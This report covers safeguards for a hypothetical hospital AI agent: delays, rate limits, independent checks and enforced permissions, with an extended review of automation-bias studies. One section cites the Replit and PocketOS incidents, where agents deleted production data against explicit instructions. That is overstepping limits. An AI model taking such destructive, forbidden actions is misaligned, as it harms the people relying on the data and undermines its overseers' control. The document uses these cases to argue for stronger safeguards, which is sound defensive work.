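Some actions cannot be undone. The hospital cannot recall a letter that a patient has read, but it can hold outgoing letters for an hour. The delay makes no difference to a letter about next month's appointment. It could harm a patient whose letter says to come in today, so staff would have to send urgent messages another way.

Spending and retry limits guard against a different kind of accident, such as a system that retries a failed request all weekend. They work like circuit breakers, and the hospital can put similar limits on harmful actions. Suppose the agent misreads a notice and concludes that a clinic with 60 appointments will close on Monday. It could cancel all 60 within a minute, but a limit of five cancellations an hour would give staff time to notice after the first few. If the clinic really is closing, the agent would need about 12 hours to cancel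 everything unless a manager raised the limit.

Verification is independent only if it uses information that the agent did not supply. A second agent that reads the first one's summary of the patient's letter will probably accept the withdrawal, but one that reads the original letter might notice the new date. Software could also check the booking program for another appointment and hold the cancellation if the patient has one. The model in the chain of calculations also did far better when it had a correct value to compare with.

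The hospital can save time by checking only the actions that are hard to reverse. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions a day, and four are hard to reverse. If each check takes five minutes, checking those four would add 20 minutes of work a day, while checking all 200 would add almost 17 hours. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions need a check, and a mistake could let a harmful action through unchecked. A person can approve the risky actions instead, but that helps only if the person examines each request.

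### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

Lemkin told the Replit agent to change nothing, and the PocketOS agent could list the rules it had broken. A model processes a written instruction as text, along with the task, the error messages and the rest of the conversation, so the instruction makes a forbidden command less likely but doesn't rule it out. Software that enforces a limit checks each command after the model writes it and blocks forbidden ones, regardless of how the instruction and the task influenced the model's output.

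Even a model that almost always follows instructions can eventually break one. Suppose a company tells its agents not to delete data, and they ignore that instruction once in every 10,000 decisions where it applies. If they make 1,000 such decisions a week, the company should expect about five violations a year. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent. If the agents don't have permission to delete data, those attempts would only produce error messages.

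A limit enforced on the server that holds the data applies to every route an agent might use to reach it. A harness can require approval before it passes on a deletion, but an agent that can write and run its own programs may send the command another way. At PocketOS, the deletion command went to Railway's API, so the 48-hour window in the dashboard offered no protection.

Enforced limits cover only what somebody thought to forbid. A token that cannot delete a volume may still be able to overwrite everything on it. An instruction such as "ask before doing anything you cannot undo" also applies to actions the permissions don't mention, and a model will often follow it. The hospital should give its agent that instruction, but set the agent's permissions on the assumption that the agent will sometimes ignore the instruction.

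## Measuring how much people rely on AI output

Several of the hospital's safeguards depend on people. The nurse reads the letters that have no flag, staff complete faulty forms, and somebody approves the agent's riskier actions. These safeguards work only if people overrule the software when it is wrong and accept its output when it is right. The hospital can measure both, but not by counting how often the nurse agrees with the software.

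### Errors of omission and commission

Much of the theory comes from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task that included watching instruments. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. The instruments were always right, so these students could have ignored the aid, yet they did worse at monitoring than students without one. They missed events that the aid did not announce (errors of omission) and followed a wrong instruction from the aid even though the instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

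The nurse makes an error of omission if she marks an urgent letter as routine because it has no flag, and an error of commission if she marks a routine letter as urgent because of a false alarm.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both kinds of error by how people divide their attention. Complacency means people notice fewer faults when a machine does a job than when they do it themselves, because they are attending to something else. Automation bias affects the decision, so it can occur even when someone has looked at the evidence. The two overlap, but the hospital's records can help separate them. If the nurse never opened the page that mentions weight loss, complacency is a likely explanation. If she opened it and still marked the letter as routine, she may have given the missing flag too much weight, or the letter may have been hard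 to judge.

Researchers need to observe how much people rely on a machine, because what people say can differ from what they do. Parasuraman and Manzey describe an experiment in which pilots received a false alert to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

### Why people check less

Complacency appears most often when people have several tasks at once. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey as finding that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when their mental load is heavy. A nurse who answers the telephone while reading letters is therefore more likely to skip the check than one who only reads letters.

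Whether someone relies too much on AI output also depends on how much effort checking takes. The nurse can read the form quickly, but to verify it she has to open the scanned letter and compare the two. If that takes three minutes, checking the roughly 900 unflagged letters would take 45 hours a week, and she would find about five urgent patients. It would be unreasonable to call her biased for checking some letters less closely than others. The hospital can call her complacent only if it has decided how much checking it expects and given her time to do it.

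The Tempe investigators noted that a good record makes people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. When people see a machine fail, their trust drops and recovers slowly, but the nurse seldom learns of a failure soon enough to lose trust. Among the letters without a flag, she reads about 180 routine ones for every urgent one. If the developers halved the number of urgent letters that the software misses, she would read about 360 for each urgent one, and might become worse at finding the urgent letters that remained.

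Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not prevent either problem.

### Why agreement proves nothing

Suppose the software is right about 180 of 200 letters and wrong about 20. Three nurses review them:

| Nurse | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Agreement with the software | Correct final decisions |
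|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 90% |
| B | 180 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 90% | 100% |
| C | 160 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 90% | 80% |

Nurses B and C agree with the software equally often, but B corrects all its mistakes, while C accepts all of them and makes 20 of her own. Agreement can also be high when a nurse reads every letter carefully and the program is nearly always right.

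Even the number of wrong outputs a nurse accepts does not measure how much the software influenced her, because she might have made the same mistakes alone. To find out, the hospital can use the following test:

1. The nurse judges a letter without seeing the flag and records her decision.
2. She sees whether the software flagged the letter, and decides again.
3. Staff compare both decisions with the patient's known outcome.
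4. The set includes letters on which the software is known to be wrong, both missed urgent cases and false alarms.

The letters on which her first decision differs from the software's output are the informative ones:

| First decision | Software | If she switches | If she keeps her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Harmful switch | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Helpful switch | Missed correction |

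Harmful switches measure overreliance, and missed corrections measure underreliance. Each needs its own denominator:

harmful switch rate = harmful switches / cases where she was right and the software was wrong

missed correction rate = missed corrections / cases where she was wrong and the software was right

Suppose the nurse makes 10 harmful switches in 200 letters, a rate of 5 percent. If she was initially right and the software wrong on only 20 of those letters, she gave up a correct decision in half of those cases. Ten helpful switches would leave her overall accuracy unchanged and hide the harmful ones, so the hospital should report the two kinds of switch separately.

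This test probably understates her reliance in everyday work, because having to decide first makes her read letters she might otherwise only skim. As a second test, the hospital can randomly assign comparable letters to be reviewed with or without flags from the start and compare how many urgent patients the nurse finds in each group. That test includes the effect of skimming, but it cannot show which decisions the software changed.

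### Radiologists and pathologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how much medical specialists rely on AI suggestions. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at about 82 and 46 percent, but they were still wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison does not show how each radiologist would have rated the same images without a suggestion.

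In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with help from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because 25 percent is the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test.

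In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert moved to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these switches, 29 were helpful and 38 were harmful. Yet the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Average error can fall even when most switches are harmful, because an expert who moves from 80 to 60 percent may become much more accurate without crossing the threshold, and a move from 24 to 26 percent may cross it with hardly any change in accuracy.

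Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7 percent, meaning that experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 estimates. The 560 include estimates where such a switch was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert's first answer was wrong. The rate must be higher among experts who were right at first and then received wrong advice. However, people who estimate the same image twice may give different answers even without advice. The study had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with it.

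For numerical estimates, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 30, the weight given to the advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. That isn't excessive in itself, because averaging two equally good and independent estimates is sensible. More worryingly, experts also moved towards inaccurate advice, though less strongly.

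Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches in each half, but the average weight of advice was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. Estimates after harmful switches were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though this difference in error is weak evidence because it is based on only 19 cases in each half.

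More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so the hospital should not treat a nurse's confidence as a sign that she has checked the AI's output.

### Checking numbers in company reports

Few experiments with specialists are large enough to detect small effects. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 online workers for a simpler task. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a number that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the number was correct. The researchers had written these numbers themselves to control the errors. They measured how often workers accepted a wrong number (undercorrection) or rejected a right one (overcorrection).

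They randomly varied three conditions:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a number had to enter the right one | They rejected fewer numbers, both wrong and right |
| Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No meaningful effect on the other seven tables |
| Whether the most accurate 10 percent would earn a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful effect |

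Bengio and colleagues correctly cite the first result as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correction takes more effort. But the extra work did not make people less accurate overall. Accuracy was 68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without it, because people also rejected fewer correct numbers when the requirement was in place. A statistical model that adjusted for other differences found no effect on accuracy.

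The second result may not contradict the theory that a good record makes people less watchful, because three correct suggestions are a very short record compared with months of work beside a reliable system. The bonus may have failed because it was small and most people were unlikely to win it, or because they were already trying their best.

People with a favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong numbers and were less accurate. However, Beck and colleagues had measured attitudes a week earlier for fewer than half of the participants, and they could not assign attitudes at random. The design also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. If software is right 95% of the time, a sceptic who rejects many correct outputs could easily do worse than someone who trusts it.

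The kind of error mattered much more than any of the three conditions. People caught 82 percent of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77 percent when the number came from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply a rule about which emissions count, they caught only 31 percent. In one table the suggestion was right but hard to verify without specialist knowledge, and only 21 percent of people accepted it. People may have checked carefully and still lacked the knowledge to judge. The study had no group that did the task without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the accepted errors resulted from trusting the AI.

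### Military cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to the enemy, and the researchers recorded this first answer. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

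The analysis of right and wrong advice covers the easier rounds with an AI adviser. Across all these rounds, including those with right advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent) and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9 percent). In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for differences such as practice scores.

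The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets had chosen to attend a military academy, volunteered for the study and took part three years later than the public. They were also much better at the task, with 77 percent of their practice answers correct. The public got 52 percent right, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets did use information about the adviser more selectively. They switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public switched about as often whether or not the adviser had been tested. Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a person.

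Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make underreliance far more common than overreliance. But that figure probably includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The study defines following advice as switching to it, and its totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI confirmed the first answer. The hospital can avoid this mistake by calculating the missed correction rate only from cases in which the nurse's first decision was wrong.

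Underreliance can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

### Doctors using language models

In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

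The doctors who had GPT-4 evidently gained little from it, even though the model alone did better than they did. They may have rejected good answers, or they may have asked poor questions, whereas the researchers gave the model careful instructions when they tested it alone. Recording each doctor's diagnosis before and after using the model would have helped distinguish these explanations.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, each diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, and those who received only correct suggestions scored 85 percent. After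 statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 percentage points.

Training did not fully protect these doctors from wrong AI suggestions, but every participant had received it, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Half of the suggestions shown to the test group were wrong. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary use, which would do less harm in total but could make each mistake harder to notice.

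### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool such as a calculator to help them reason.

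Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong. People also became more confident after using it, even when it had misled them.

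With those figures, people would benefit on average from any chatbot that was right more than 37.5 percent of the time, because 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. Relying on the chatbot could therefore be reasonable, even though it led people to accept answers they could have checked in a minute. The results do not show whether people had stopped thinking or had decided that thinking was not worth the effort, so they do not establish the loss of control that "surrender" suggests. In either case, people who accept answers without checking them do not provide the second check that an organisation may need on its software.

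In the later experiments, wrong answers still affected people when they were under time pressure, and when they were paid for each right answer and given immediate feedback. Payment and feedback did improve overall accuracy, unlike the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice, even wrong advice, were less willing to admit that they did not know, and that this effect persisted when accuracy was rewarded. If the nurse's screen offers only "urgent" and "routine", the hospital cannot observe this effect.

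The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments ran on GPT-4o, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The model's age matters less here than in a test of AI performance, because the researchers controlled which answers were wrong. The puzzles are a bigger limitation, because they are designed to mislead people who answer quickly, and a mistake harms nobody. The 15-point loss therefore cannot serve as an estimate for nurses or doctors.

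### What the nurse adds to the hospital's software

None of these experiments measured how often a nurse notices an urgent letter that has no flag, which is what the hospital most needs to know. Most tested whether people accept a wrong answer they can see, whereas the nurse sees only the absence of a flag, among hundreds of letters that rightly have none. The hospital can still calculate what different catch rates would mean for its patients, again with invented figures.

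The software misses 4.85 of the 50 urgent letters in an average week. Assuming the nurse never rejects a correct flag, only the patients whose letters the software missed are at risk. If she catches 90 percent of those letters on her own, about 0.5 urgent letters a week remain in the routine queue. If she has come to rely on the flag and catches only 30 percent, 3.4 remain.

A fault such as the new letter template reduces the software's sensitivity to 70 percent, so that it misses 15 urgent letters a week:

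| Software's sensitivity | Share of missed letters the nurse catches | Urgent letters still missed per week |
|---|---|---|
| 90.3% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 90.3% | 30% | 3.4 |
| 70% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 10.5 |
| No software | 90% of all urgent letters | 5.0 |

When the software is faulty, the nurse who catches 30 percent of the urgent letters it misses leaves 10.5 of them in the routine queue, about twice as many as a careful nurse would leave without software. To match the careful nurse, she would have to catch at least two-thirds of the letters the software missed.

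The hospital would probably not notice her reliance before the fault. In a normal week, even a nurse who caught none of the urgent letters the software missed would leave 4.85 in the queue, slightly fewer than the 5 she would miss by reading carefully without the software. Results would look as good as they did before the hospital bought it, even though the nurse no longer provided a second check.

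The assumption that she never rejects a correct flag is generous. Let s be the software's sensitivity, c the share of its misses that she catches, and r the share of correct flags that she rejects. The number of urgent letters missed per week is then:

missed = 50 × [(1 − s)(1 − c) + s × r]

If she catches 90 percent of the software's misses but rejects one correct flag in 20, she misses about 2.7 urgent letters, compared with 0.5 if she rejects none. If she rejects one in ten, she misses 5, as many as she would without the software. A hospital that responded to overreliance by telling its nurse to distrust the flag could therefore lose the software's whole benefit.

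The hospital can measure c by adding fictitious, unflagged urgent letters to the nurse's normal work. Bengio and colleagues mention similar tests, known as reliance drills. Two letters a day would give 40 in four weeks. If the nurse caught 12 of them, her true rate would probably lie between about 16 and 44 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish her from a nurse who catches 90 percent. Collecting 40 real misses would take about eight weeks, and staff might not learn the outcomes until much later.

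The drill would triple the number of urgent letters without a flag, from about 5 to about 15 a week, which might make the nurse more alert. Adding the letters more slowly would disturb her work less. The letters should also cover different kinds of software fault. If the form is correct but the risk model scored it too low, she can recognise the urgency from the form. If the form has lost a symptom, she can find it only by opening the letter, and if the scanner has lost the page, she can notice only that something is missing. She might catch nearly all of the first kind and almost none of the last, and a single average could hide that difference.

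## Designing interfaces and procedures that reduce overreliance

Suppose a drill shows that the hospital's nurse catches only 30 percent of the urgent letters the software misses. Telling her to be more careful gives her neither more time nor more information. The hospital can instead change what her screen shows, when it shows it, or which letters she reads. Each option has a cost:

| Change | How it might reduce overreliance | Main cost |
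|---|---|---|
| Explain the output | She can check the reasons | A plausible reason for a wrong output may mislead her |
| Show how uncertain the software is | She can concentrate on doubtful letters | She may stop checking when the software appears certain |
| Ask for her judgement first | She forms her own view before she sees the flag | Extra time on each letter |
| Delay the flag or make it optional | She has a reason to start reading without it | Waiting, annoyance and correct flags that she never sees |
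| Train her on the software's errors | She learns what to look for | Training time, and lessons that an update can make obsolete |
| Hold her accountable | A mistake matters more to her | She may mark too many letters as urgent to protect herself |
| Divide the letters | Either she or the software decides alone | No second check |

### Explanations

An explanation is information that software shows along with its output, such as the words that raised a letter's score most. Designers hoped people would notice bad reasons and reject the output. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered questions from a law school admission test. The study used items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct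 the other's mistakes.

Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text (for the reviews) or a short argument (for the test questions). On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

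The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right but less accurate when it was wrong. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, highlighting the praise makes the AI's answer of "positive" look justified, and the reader may stop before the complaint.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a better result with mazes. In five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a line from the start to its chosen exit, and when the answer was wrong, the line went through a wall.

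The line made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not have this benefit, because people had to trace them through the maze. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero.

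These results can be reconciled if people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves. Checking whether a highlighted phrase represents a whole review requires reading the review, which is as much work as doing the task. By contrast, following a line drawn through a large maze is much quicker than finding the way out. Explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier than doing the task. Otherwise, they can make people more confident in the output than they should be.

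Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compared 29 results from other studies. In all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence produced it without any explanation. The pattern is clear, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld classified the explanations, and knowing them could have influenced how they classified doubtful cases.

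The hospital could show the nurse the sentence behind each flag, cut directly from the scanned letter. She could then check in seconds whether the letter mentions weight loss. She could not check this from a list of how much each field contributed to the score, or from the language model's summary, which may contain the same mistake as the form.

An unflagged letter is harder to check, because no single sentence can prove that it contains nothing urgent. Explanations can therefore help the nurse reject false alarms, but they do little for the patients the system misses, who are in more danger. For unflagged letters, it would help more to show evidence that the letter is complete, such as a picture of its last lines. If they break off mid-sentence, she can see at once that a page is missing.

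A display can also warn people about a particular weakness of the AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole. Their decisions were less biased when they saw AI recommendations with charts of the AI's possible ethnic bias than when they decided without AI. However, the researchers had balanced the recommendations, and adding the charts improved fairness only marginally more than the recommendations alone. The bias figures were random, so any benefit from the charts probably came from making people more alert.

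### Displayed uncertainty

A confidence figure takes almost no time to read, but it has to be calibrated. If software gives many outputs a confidence of 90 percent, about 90 percent of them should be right. The model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews was accurate but poorly calibrated, so they corrected its confidence figures before the experiment. The hospital can check calibration by grouping past letters by score and counting how many in each group proved urgent, and it has to repeat the check after every update.

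It is less certain that showing the AI's confidence improves decisions. Bansal and colleagues showed it to every participant who had the AI's help, so they could not separate its effect from the effect of the AI's answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, neither confidence figures nor explanations made a significant difference. Either could still help on some tasks, as the maze experiments suggest explanations do.

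*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that language models' fluent, assured wording conveys more confidence than an answer deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a display that might counteract this impression. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in its advice on three of the cases.

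According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the display combines a figure for the model's overall accuracy with a colour for its confidence in each case. Doctors can use the figure to judge how often to expect an error and the colour to judge which cases to check. Because the same doctors received both, the trial can test the effect of the combination but not of either part alone. In the hospital, a colour would not help with a missing page, because the risk model would give a low score with high confidence.

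### A judgement before the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist, that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals.

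Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people found the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
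| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The results of the three forcing functions did not differ significantly. All of them reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people who received wrong advice still did much worse than people without AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing functions must have lowered accuracy elsewhere. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, which implies that people using the forcing functions found the right ingredient in about 67 percent of the meals with correct advice, compared with 72 percent when they saw the suggestion immediately. This rough calculation suggests that people rejected more good advice. The 19-point gain on wrong advice and the 5-point loss on correct advice would cancel out if the AI were wrong about 21 percent of the time. If it were wrong less often than that, the same forcing functions would lower overall accuracy.

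The hospital's software is wrong on only about 6 percent of letters, but missing an urgent patient is much worse than raising a false alarm. The hospital may therefore reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to find more urgent patients. It has less reason to require a first judgement on every letter.

Forcing functions can also annoy people. Participants rated designs with them as more complex than those that showed suggestions immediately, though differences in liking and trust were inconclusive. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy demanding mental work chose the best complete replacement 2 percent of the time without a forcing function and 11 percent with one. Among the others, the increase from 3 to 6 percent could have been due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

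Evidence from clinicians is less clear about whether AI advice should come before or after the user's own judgement. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians used a version of GPT adapted for collaboration, either as a first or a second opinion. They outscored clinicians with conventional resources by 9.9 percentage points when the AI came first and by 6.8 points when it came second. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The trial compared overall diagnostic scores, so a benefit limited to cases where the AI's advice was wrong might not show up.

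Making advice optional does not remove the danger either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the planted errors still lowered the average score of the group exposed to them. If the nurse had to click to see a flag, she might click every time out of habit, or not click at all on a busy day and miss correct flags.

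### Training and accountability

The doctors in that trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, so general knowledge of AI is not enough to prevent overreliance. Practice with a system's actual errors might work better, but many people in the maze experiments still accepted wrong answers when checking took a lot of effort. They had all practised with the AI before the test, received immediate feedback and seen it make mistakes.

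On the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, contrary to the results on the other tasks. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes about books without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw such obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less. They proposed this after seeing the results, and the experiment was not designed to test whether such training works.

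The hospital could train the nurse with letters on which its own software failed, including one with a missing page, one in the new template and one that the risk model scored too low despite a complete form. The training should show her the right answer immediately, because that rarely happens in everyday work. A new version of the software may fail on different letters, so the hospital would have to update the examples. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than education did. That is a reason to combine training with a change to the screen.

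Accountability gives people more reason to check. The closest evidence from the maze experiments is about money. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, the 114 participants accepted fewer wrong answers. Payment also helped in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but not in the one by Beck and colleagues.

Having to justify a decision to a colleague is different from being offered a bonus, and its effect depends on what the nurse has to justify. If managers criticise her only for missing urgent patients, her safest choice is to mark more letters as urgent, which would delay the patients who really are urgent. A senior nurse could instead review a few of her decisions each week, including correct ones, and check whether she had the time and information to make them, though this would take up the senior nurse's time.

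### When people and AI do better together

An organisation that adds a person to an AI system usually hopes the two together will perform better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this using experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They reported the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

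| Combination compared with | Circumstances | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All experiments | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | All experiments | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone | People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone | The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The better of the two alone | Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone | Creating content such as text | +0.19 (could be chance) |

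The combinations of people and AI usually did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. One experiment, in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks, illustrates how people's own skill matters. People recognised fake hotel reviews only 55 percent of the time on their own and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81 percent of the time on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

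If that is right, human review could become less useful as software improves, unless the reviewer has information that the software lacks. The nurse has such information because she can read the original letter or telephone the doctor, but she loses that advantage if her screen shows only the completed form.

In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22) but could easily be due to chance, so dividing the work is a plausible idea with little evidence to support it.

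The hospital could send letters with very high scores straight to the urgent clinic, if the rules on human oversight allow it. A mistake there would usually waste an appointment rather than delay a sick patient. The nurse could assess poorly scanned letters and those with unfamiliar templates without seeing the software's flag, because the software is least reliable on them. Leaving the lowest-scoring letters to the software alone would save the most time, but they may include a letter that has lost its page about weight loss.

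### Laboratory results and routine work

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong much more often than most organisations would accept, a point *Augmentation or erosion?* makes about the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Frequent errors make the effect of wrong advice easier to measure, but they also give participants more chances than the nurse has to become suspicious.

The experiments were also short, at about 15 minutes for the meals and 13 for the reviews, so they cannot show whether a remedy still works after six months. A nurse who has entered thousands of first judgements may start to click "routine" automatically and wait for the flag. The hospital can watch for this by recording how long she takes and how often she changes her mind, and by repeating the drill every few months.

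Trials with language models mostly use written cases too, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is an exception, reporting a randomised trial in real clinics. Software trained to tell whether doctors' notes came from consultations with or without the chatbot's help did little better than chance. The recorded diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

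The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote. The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it is weak evidence about whether doctors accepted occasional errors. If a doctor accepted one wrong statement in 50 consultations, the notes as a whole would look much the same. Unlike the laboratory experiments, the trial did not plant errors, so it cannot show how often doctors would have rejected them.

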